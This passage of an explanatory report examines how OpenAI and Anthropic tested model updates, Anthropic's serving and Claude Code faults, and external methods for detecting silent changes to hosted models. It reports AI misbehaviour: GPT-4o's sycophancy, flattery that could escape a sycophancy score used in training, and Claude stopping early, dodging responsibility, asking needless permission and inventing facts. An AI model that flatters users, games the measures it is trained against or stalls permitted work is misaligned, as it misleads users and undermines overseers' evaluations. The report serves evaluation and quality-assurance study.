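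Users' later attachment to GPT-4o suggests that preference is a poor guide here even over longer periods. OpenAI planned to retire the model in August 2025 but kept it for paying subscribers after a backlash. When the company withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, the model still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Users may have been attached to it for reasons other than its sycophancy.

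### Blocking a launch on a vague concern

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking on rough measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B results look good. It also promised to:

- give spot checks more weight in the final decision
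- let some volunteers try certain models before release
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The last promise matters to anyone who relies on an earlier check of ChatGPT. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and its release notes included too little detail about what had changed.

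Blocking updates because of qualitative concerns will sometimes delay good ones. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would flag three of the five faulty ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones. Blocking every flagged update would delay about six sound updates for each faulty one caught, which would be worthwhile only if a faulty launch did more than about six times as much harm as a delay.

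These figures are invented, but a faulty launch probably does far more harm than that in a product that had 500 million weekly users. False alarms would also be rare, since at five major updates a year the rule would delay about one sound update. A team that changes its prompt every day would get far more false alarms, and its managers might start to ignore the testers.

The delay can also be short. Testers who say a model feels off can spend a few days collecting examples and working out what bothers them, and the team can then write a test for it. If the test finds no problem, the update goes ahead. OpenAI's post doesn't specify how many testers must object, how strongly, or who can overrule them, so the rule still depends heavily on the decision-maker's judgement.

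### What OpenAI has published since

The system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a section on sycophancy. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.) On a fixed set of conversations likely to provoke sycophancy, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic answers was 69 per cent lower for free users and 75 per cent lower for paying users. These tests measured sycophancy directly in live answers, which fixed a central weakness of the April tests.

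OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the training score and the evaluation use the same definition of sycophancy, a model could do well on both while flattering people in ways that neither detects. The LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive* makes a similar argument, although it considers the reduction in blatant flattery a large improvement. Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's claim of progress. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the research group Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

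The GPT-5 results don't show whether the new test would have stopped the April update. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the latest version of GPT-4o, not with the version it had withdrawn, and the card gives no score that would block a launch. Running the test on the withdrawn version, a known bad update, and on its predecessor would show whether the test can distinguish them.

A test for one quality doesn't cover related ones. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, reducing sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 models didn't consistently make them better at refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's testing had a similar gap after GPT-5's launch. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of psychosis or mania. Neither test existed when OpenAI launched the 15 August version of its default model. When tested later, that version gave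 acceptable answers in 51 per cent of the emotional-reliance cases and 27 per cent of the mental-health ones, compared with 98 and 93 per cent for the October version. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low scores exaggerate how often the problem arose in ordinary use.

Those two tests became a standard part of OpenAI's safety review. Later system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but readers of these cards can't tell whether it does or how the scores have changed. The closest test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) checks whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that a patient's own diagnosis influenced the model's answer, so it mainly measures how well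 the monitor detects that influence, not how often the model gives in to it.

A newer method addresses unmeasured qualities more directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how, before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company took past ChatGPT conversations and had the new model rewrite the final reply. Automated graders labelled these replies for known problems, and OpenAI also searched them for new kinds of misbehaviour but found none. Because the method replaces only the last reply, it can't show how a conversation would have developed if the new model had been agreeing with the user from the start.

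OpenAI still releases updates when its checks give conflicting results. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests, and GPT-5.3 Instant did worse on self-harm. The clearest case is the August 2026 update described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 per cent of the new default Sol model's replies broke OpenAI's policy, a statistically significant increase from 3.3 per cent for the June version it replaced. OpenAI released the update because it saw no increase in undesirable replies during live experiments, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

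This decision resembles the one in April 2025, but OpenAI had better live evidence for it because it looked for undesirable replies instead of relying on whether users were pleased. The new model also did better on self-harm than the May version, which broke the policy in 14.8 per cent of replies. System cards cover models OpenAI released, so they wouldn't necessarily record a launch it blocked.

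A/B tests are weak at detecting harmful replies because such replies are rare and the tests are small, which OpenAI gave as the reason for the wide error bars on its GPT-5.1 results. Suppose the old version gives a certain kind of harmful reply once in every 10,000 replies, and each version writes 50,000 replies during the experiment. The old version would produce about five harmful replies, and a version twice as bad would produce about ten. But if the two versions were equally safe and produced 15 harmful replies in total, the new one would still produce at least ten of them about 15 per cent of the time, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a doubling of the harm.

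## Anthropic's quality faults of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 undid a change to the model itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published post-mortems on two later periods when Claude's answers got worse for reasons it says were unrelated to the models' weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first to the software and servers that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces the second to Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read, edit and run a programmer's code. As with OpenAI's account, most of the details come from the company that made the mistakes.

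| Fault or change | Began | Fixed or reversed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (later on other companies' clouds) | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted token probabilities | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Most probable token dropped | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 |
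| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning discarded at every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Misrouted requests and corrupted probabilities

In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing some servers for a context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or word fragment.) From 5 August, 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4 went to these servers by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent many more short requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

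About 30 per cent of the Claude Code users who made requests in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect that many users because each one sends many requests through a coding tool. If every request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, a user would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one misrouted message after about 45 requests. The chances weren't actually independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some users got a run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong, so their reports contradicted each other.

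The second fault came from a wrong setting on some servers behind Anthropic's own API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change after eight days and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

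### How the most probable token disappeared

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The serving software then discards the unlikely ones and picks at random from the rest, favoring the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the software should always choose the most probable token. Claude is too large for one chip, so the software has to sort probabilities spread across many chips.

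The third fault developed in this sorting step over nine months:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround for that case.
2. In August 2025, they traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could run some steps in 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes disagreed, and the token dropped out.
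3. Later that month, Anthropic deployed rewritten code that fixed the rounding problem. It removed the workaround because it believed it had solved the root cause.
4. This exposed a second fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, called approximate top-k. The method should make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, where they hardly matter. Because of a compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could lose the most probable token. This happened only with certain model configurations and certain batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

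Rounding alone can remove a token. In an invented example, the top token has a probability of 0.4010. One step, working in 32 bits, calculates a cut-off of 0.4010 from that probability and keeps only tokens at or above it. Another step supplies the same probability in 16 bits, where the nearest available number is about 0.4004, so the top token falls below the cut-off and is removed.

Dropping the most probable token can make a model's output much worse. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95 per cent as the capital of France and the software drops it, the answer comes from options that share the remaining 5 per cent.

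The workaround had become part of the configuration Anthropic validated, and it was preventing a fault nobody knew about. Rerunning the December test after removing the workaround would probably not have revealed this fault, because the new code had fixed the December problem. A better test would have compared the approximate method with an exact calculation at many batch sizes. The engineers' test code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so it could have served as a reliable reference.

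InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a software engineer, who noticed that Anthropic's published test code only printed its results and did not check them automatically. He also criticised the company for planning more model evaluations instead of more tests of this kind. He has a point, because a test of one calculation has a right answer and no sampling noise. But the bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after the sorting step, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. A test of that step alone could have passed while the live system failed.

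Anthropic switched to the exact method, which had become fast enough to use. This fix changed the outputs slightly, and Anthropic warns that in rare cases users may want to re-tune a setting that controls how many unlikely tokens the software discards. Customers who had validated their products on the old behaviour had another small change to check.

### Why the 2025 tests missed the faults

Before changing its serving systems, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers do spot checks, and tries the change on a small canary group. These tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a stray character breaks a program, Claude may see the error message and correct the line. A benchmark that scores only the finished program records a success, even though the user saw gibberish and waited longer.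 Counting stray characters or failed attempts would reveal more than scoring only the finished program.

Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The routing fault would have been hard to detect in an average score. Suppose misrouted answers scored ten points lower than normal ones. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall score would fall by only 0.08 points. If answers changed as often as in the earlier 500-question example, a team would need about 1.6 million questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the loss. In the worst hour of misrouting, it would need about 4,000. If it sent every question to the long-context servers, it would need only about 100, so testing each group of servers separately takes far fewer questions than measuring the average more precisely.

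Comparing hardware platforms would have been another way to find the faults. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and its stated standard is that users should get answers of the same quality whichever chip produces them. This standard can't require identical text, because the chips round and add numbers differently, so engineers have to decide how much difference to allow. If they apply an allowance for harmless rounding to average scores, it can also let through a serious fault that affects few requests.

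Comparing the probabilities of individual tokens is more sensitive than comparing scores, because a long answer gives hundreds of comparisons instead of one and a missing top token is easy to tell from a rounding difference. Amazon's and Google's clouds could also have served as baselines in late August. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither. Sending the same questions to Anthropic's own service and to Google's cloud would have compared nearly identical models with and without the faults.

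Every extra platform adds configurations to test. In a comment quoted by InfoQ, Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, a competitor, wondered whether the flexibility was worth the drawbacks for development speed and customers.

User reports could have filled the gap, but Anthropic was slow to connect them with their causes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately suspect that day's traffic change, which looked routine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic kept those rules but promised better tools for investigating user reports, evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and continuous quality tests on the live service.

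### Three changes to Claude Code

Those continuous tests were unlikely to catch the faults of 2026, which arose in Claude Code and did not affect the underlying API. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API was working properly. That narrowed the search, but users of Claude Code were still getting worse results.

The first change was a deliberate one to Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In February 2026, Anthropic set the default for the new Opus 4.6 to high, and some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default in March.

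The tests correctly predicted that quality would fall, but Anthropic misjudged how large a loss users would accept. An average also gives little weight to the few tasks that need long reasoning, so a team that did only such tasks may have lost much more quality than the tests suggested.

Anthropic announced this change in a dialog box and later made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, which was weak evidence that they preferred it. In a reply to Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team, one user said he hadn't known about the change until the quality collapsed, and that he had lost perhaps a day's work to it. Anthropic restored the higher default after five weeks of complaints.

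Anthropic intended the second change to save users money. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps recent conversations in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached copy expires and Claude has to process the whole conversation again. Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once at that point, then go back to keeping all of it.

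A bug made Claude Code clear the old reasoning at every later turn as well. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it was doing, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Each deletion also made the cached copy useless, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

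The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, whereas a typical automated test starts a new session and runs without a pause. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One ran only on the servers that staff used. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even staff who tested the public version didn't see it. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

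A fairly simple test could have exposed the bug if the conflicting display change had been turned off. It would move the clock forward by an hour, send two messages and check that the reasoning from the first was still there after the second. One message would not be enough, because the old reasoning was meant to be cleared once.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated review tool. The tool found the bug with Opus 4.7 and all the relevant code repositories, but not with Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it concerns one bug the engineers had already located. Anthropic doesn't report how many false warnings the tool gave, and before the investigation nobody would have known for certain which repositories were relevant.

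The changes overlapped, so a user who compared one week with the next could not have told what caused a difference in quality. When Anthropic restored the higher effort setting on 7 April, people with long sessions still had the reasoning bug. Six days after Anthropic fixed that bug, it introduced the third change on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

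Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which helps on hard problems but uses more tokens. Before its release, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and found no regression, so it released the line with the model.

During the investigation, engineers ran an ablation, in which they removed individual lines from the prompt and measured how the results changed, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One of these evaluations showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line.

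The post-mortem doesn't explain why shorter text made Claude worse at coding. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user's plausible theory that Claude may notice a mismatch when it describes its checks as it works, and that an instruction to be brief discourages it from describing them.

The original tests may have covered the wrong tasks or been too small. If the drop was 3 percentage points, a paired test like the earlier 500-question example would miss it about half the time. Running the same test for more weeks would not help if it used the same questions each time.

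An ablation measures a line's effect while all the others are present, which matters because Anthropic says the length limit did harm in combination with other prompt changes. But removing one line at a time can miss duplicates. If two lines are both instructions to be brief, removing either one may change little, even though removing both would help. Engineers can catch such duplicates by also removing groups of related lines.

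The method also produces false alarms. Suppose a team checks each line of a 40-line prompt on five evaluations. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, about ten of the 200 comparisons would look significant even if no line had any effect. A team should therefore repeat a suspicious result on new questions before acting on it. Anthropic doesn't give the number of questions or the margin of error behind its 3 per cent figure. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although both presumably answered the same questions.

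Removing the line immediately was still reasonable, since the main downside was some extra words. Deleting a safety instruction because of a suspicious result would require much stronger evidence.

### What the users' own log audit could establish

Some customers had tried to measure the decline themselves. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files on GitHub. The fullest version is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted by benvanik (2026). VibeCodeHQ identifies him as Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on open-source compiler software. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs.

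| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These are mechanical counts, and they changed a great deal. They are good evidence that Claude was behaving differently on these projects and gave Anthropic a strong reason to investigate, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause.

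InfoQ concludes that the symptoms in the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates don't fit well. In the audit's weekly figures, files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 5.2 two weeks later and 2.5 in the first week of March. Nearly all of this drop came before the first of the three changes could have had much effect. The data end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the reasoning bug and none of the period with the length limit.

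The user's work changed at the same time. In February, he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a project, and in early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Judging by the audit's percentages, the "good" period contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the "degraded" one. Different tasks need different amounts of reading, which may be why the ratio fell by three-quarters within the "good" period.

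Some of the logs are probably missing. According to the audit, Claude deleted many of the January files. For February, the audit counts 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, although a coding tool should make at least one request for each prompt. If the February logs are also incomplete, the reported 80-fold rise in requests by March is unreliable.

Another headline figure comes from a script that caught Claude stopping too early, avoiding responsibility or asking for unnecessary permission. It fired 173 times in 17 days after 8 March and never before, but the earlier zero may only mean that the script wasn't running yet, since the user wrote it in response to this behaviour. Searching the older conversations for the phrases the script matched would have given a fair comparison.

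The audit's main claim is that quality fell as Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning. bcherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. The audit's own estimates support him on this point. The audit estimated how much Claude had reasoned from the length of a signature attached to each block of reasoning. In the first days of March, when nearly all the reasoning was still visible, the estimated amount was already 75 per cent below its earlier level. Once all the reasoning was hidden, it was 73 per cent below that level.

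Cherny suggested other causes. One was adaptive thinking, introduced with Opus 4.6, in which the model decides how long to reason. It became the default on 9 February, a date that fits the audit better than the dates of the changes in the post-mortem. He later commented that he had read five sessions from another user, all run at high effort. Claude had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He was investigating whether adaptive thinking allocated too little reasoning to some turns. One person who then switched it off reported a huge improvement, but another still had poor results.

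The post-mortem published later in April doesn't mention adaptive thinking. Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* quotes an Anthropic account as saying the models themselves had not regressed. This may be true of the weights, but five sessions leave open a possible fourth cause. According to Fortune (2026), users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response to their reports. Dated records like these logs, though flawed, made the complaints harder to dismiss.

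A controlled test would have run Claude several times under each setting, with the same tasks and the same saved copy of the code. Customers can run part of this test themselves, but only Anthropic could switch each internal change on and off.

### Longer trials and tests chosen by component

After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, continue the line-by-line ablations, and apply instructions written for one model only to that model. Changes that might make Claude less capable would also get a wider test set, a gradual rollout and a soak period, which is a stretch of limited use before full release.

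A soak period gives rare situations time to occur. A few days of limited use would have included many sessions left idle for over an hour, though engineers would have needed to examine those sessions separately to see the effect. A soak period would have been less likely to reveal the problem with the length limit, which had already passed several weeks of internal testing. Users began complaining soon after the lower effort setting went live, so that change needed a faster decision rather than a longer trial.

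Anthropic's list concentrates on particular kinds of change. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, describes a more general way to decide what to retest. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RTP-LLM*, explain how the company maintains the shared software that runs about 100 models for its businesses. A change made for one model can damage another that uses the same component. For each change to a shared component, the team therefore selects existing configurations to retest according to four things:

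- the models that use the component
- their numerical formats, such as 16-bit or 8-bit numbers
- the way each model is divided among chips
- the route that requests take through the system.

Each output comparison uses fixed inputs, sampling settings, reference outputs and tolerances. The team runs a broader set of tests before a production release.

Alibaba also checks that the tests ran. Its system looks for incomplete reports, missing baselines and invalid measurements, and when engineers change the test software, they compare the old and new lists of cases, hardware and settings. Without these checks, a test that stopped running on one type of chip could be mistaken for one that passed.

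A version that passes then gets a canary release, in which the team compares its error rates, abnormal outputs, speed and resource use with those of the current version. A regression pauses the rollout and can trigger a rollback. Guo and colleagues explain that some bugs appear only under sustained traffic, on mixed hardware or at very large scale, so no set of stored tests would find them all.

This process might have caught some of Anthropic's 2025 faults. It would have required tests on every group of servers, including the long-context ones, after a change to request routing, and tests on every model that used the sampling code on TPUs after that code was rewritten. But batch size isn't one of the four criteria, so those tests could still have missed the compiler bug. Choosing tests by component also requires knowing which components depend on which, and nobody at Anthropic knew that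 the December workaround was protecting the approximate sorting method.

Guo and colleagues don't say how many regressions their process has caught or missed. Their main evidence of reliability is that on nearly all days in the later part of an 80-day record, fewer than 0.01 per cent of requests failed. That figure counts only requests that ended in an error, so an English answer with Thai characters in it would normally count as a success, as would most of the poor answers in Anthropic's two incidents. Alibaba has an optional monitor for repeated text and for loops in which a model keeps calling the same tools, but it catches only some kinds of bad output.

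The process can be fairly quick. Guo and colleagues give dates for four models, which were ready for full production two to four weeks after release. Most of that time was spent making them run faster. GLM-5.2 took two weeks, including one day to check its outputs against a reference.

As AI systems write more of the code, engineers may find it harder to know which components depend on which. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90 per cent of Claude Code, and that the team says nobody has a complete mental picture of it. Engineers who choose tests by affected component will then have to rely more on automated records of dependencies or on Claude's own reviews, which are not an independent check on code that Claude wrote.

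## Checking from outside whether a hosted model has changed

Some of the faults took Anthropic's engineers weeks to find, even though they could inspect their own servers, prompts and code. A customer such as the retailer can only send questions to the model and study the answers. If June's answers differ from January's, the provider may have changed the weights, the serving software or a hidden instruction, or the difference may be due to chance.

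### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is a widely shared early study of this problem. The researchers gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, which are now obsolete.

| Task | Questions | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 1,000 | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
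| Writing code that runs as delivered | 50 | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 50 | 52% | 70% |
| Giving an opinion in a survey | 1,506 | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |
| Combining facts from several sources | 7,405 | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Medical exam | 340 | 86.6% correct | 82.1% correct |

The code results depended on how the code was measured. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its code in formatting marks, despite instructions to return only code, so a website that ran the output unedited rejected it. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, June's code was better than March's.

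The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the prime-number result in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so they tried 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check, so a change in the model's guesses had looked like a collapse in skill. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that the study gave no evidence of lost ability.

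Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the figures in the table come from this revised test. The revision doesn't settle the objection, because most of the added numbers are easy to recognise as composite. By this reference's own calculation, about two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84 per cent, the same as the March version of GPT-4. The June version called almost 99 per cent of all the numbers composite, so with this prompt it no longer separated even the easily recognised composites from the other numbers.

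For a customer, the difference between lost ability and changed behaviour mainly affects how to fix the problem. A few lines of software can strip formatting marks, and a new prompt may bring back the old behaviour. But as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, the product is broken either way until somebody fixes it.

The study is also weaker evidence of silent change than later papers suggest. OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate names, so a customer could see that they were different models.

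### Comparing a service with a reference copy

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test for whether two sets of answers come from the same model. The test works best when the model's developer has published the weights, because the customer can then run a reference copy.

1. The customer chooses 20 to 25 prompts, ideally from its own work.
2. It collects about ten answers per prompt from the reference copy and ten from the service. Both use the same settings, with some randomness switched on.
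3. It measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token or character. It averages this count for pairs of reference answers, for pairs of service answers and for mixed pairs. The distance between the two sets is the first average plus the second, minus twice the third.
4. It works out how large a distance chance would produce. One way is to shuffle the answers between the two sets about 1,000 times and measure the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, the customer concludes that the service differs from the reference.

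In an invented example, each answer has 50 tokens. Two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two service answers at 14, and a mixed pair at 11. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. If the same model had written all the answers, mixed pairs would match about as often as the other pairs, and the distance would be close to zero. If only three of the 1,000 shuffles give a distance of 4 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

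Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, by storing the weights at lower precision or adding a watermark (a hidden pattern in the choice of words). With ten answers per prompt and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the test's median detection rate was 77.4 per cent. The rate was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

They then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider, and these covered four of Meta's Llama models across nine companies. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, at a stricter 1 per cent threshold, in at least five of ten repeated tests. Eleven of the 31 (35 per cent) failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

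Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

A failed test doesn't identify the cause. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and their answers were less varied than the reference copy's. A different randomness setting or a different model could have that effect.

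Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that secretly serve a cheaper model and found that model equality testing fails in harder cases. On the smaller models they tried, it detected a copy compressed to 8-bit numbers less than 20 per cent of the time. It did better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, it reported a substitution about as often as when there was none.

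Other checks that use only the text did no better. Classifiers trained to tell compressed copies from originals were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Benchmark scores were also nearly the same, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring 78.2 per cent on one benchmark and its compressed copy 77.8. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

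Cai and colleagues also warn about false alarms. They sent 100 questions to several services with randomness switched off, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copy of the same model. Differences in serving software alone can cause this, so a test can flag an honest provider.

### Cheaper tests that need no reference copy

Developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't publish the weights, so a customer has no reference copy to run. Gao and colleagues point out that the same endpoint's earlier answers can serve as the baseline instead. The test then shows whether the service has changed since it gave those answers, which is what the retailer wants to know. But the original test is expensive to run every hour, and two newer methods are far cheaper.

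*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the probabilities some services return with each token. The customer sends the letter "x" and asks for one token. The service returns it with the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the customer collects several replies, averages each token's values and compares the averages with earlier ones. A shuffling test like Gao's shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The method can detect a single step of extra training, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned the probabilities.

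Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, remove that requirement. They use border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the likeliest first token of the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that only one appears. To find border inputs, the customer sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one reply. The customer then samples each of five border inputs 50 times as a baseline, and three times at every later check.

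Both papers tested their methods on small open models that researchers had slightly altered, for example by brief extra training or deleting some weights. The score in the table is the chance that a method gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What the service must return | Score | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
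|---|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Model equality testing, randomness off | Text | 0.88 | $67 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Log probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The third and fourth rows come from the 2026 paper, which used nine models, and the others from the 2025 paper, which used five. All costs assume GPT-4.1's price. The last two costs are closer than they look because they cover different numbers of requests. Judging by the token counts, 14 cents pays for one request an hour, so a test that needs ten new replies takes ten hours, while $2.20 pays for a complete test of 15 requests every hour. Ten log-probability requests an hour, enough for a complete test, would cost about $1.40 a year. Almost any customer can afford either method, so the choice depends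 mostly on whether the service returns probabilities.

The researchers found at least one border input for only 78 per cent of 131 inexpensive endpoints. After a change, the customer may have to search for new ones, because the old ties may have disappeared. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead proposes a fixed set of ordinary prompts, which a customer can use on any endpoint and keep using after a change.

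### False alarms and live results

A customer that checks every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, it would get about 438 false alarms from a model that never changed.

Testing several border inputs makes false alarms less likely. If two tokens are equally likely, three replies to one prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time, which looks like a broken tie. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. That would still cause about nine false alarms a year, so it makes sense to act only on changes that last.

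In live trials, the researchers used much stricter rules than in the laboratory. For log probabilities, they reported a change only when the difference between two neighbouring 24-request windows was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. For border inputs, they required the readings to stay low for at least four days and then high for at least four. These rules prevent most false alarms but miss small changes the same methods caught in the laboratory.

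| | Log probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints monitored | 189 | 53 |
| Length of the trial | Over four months | 23 days |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes per endpoint per year | 0.9 | 2.4 |

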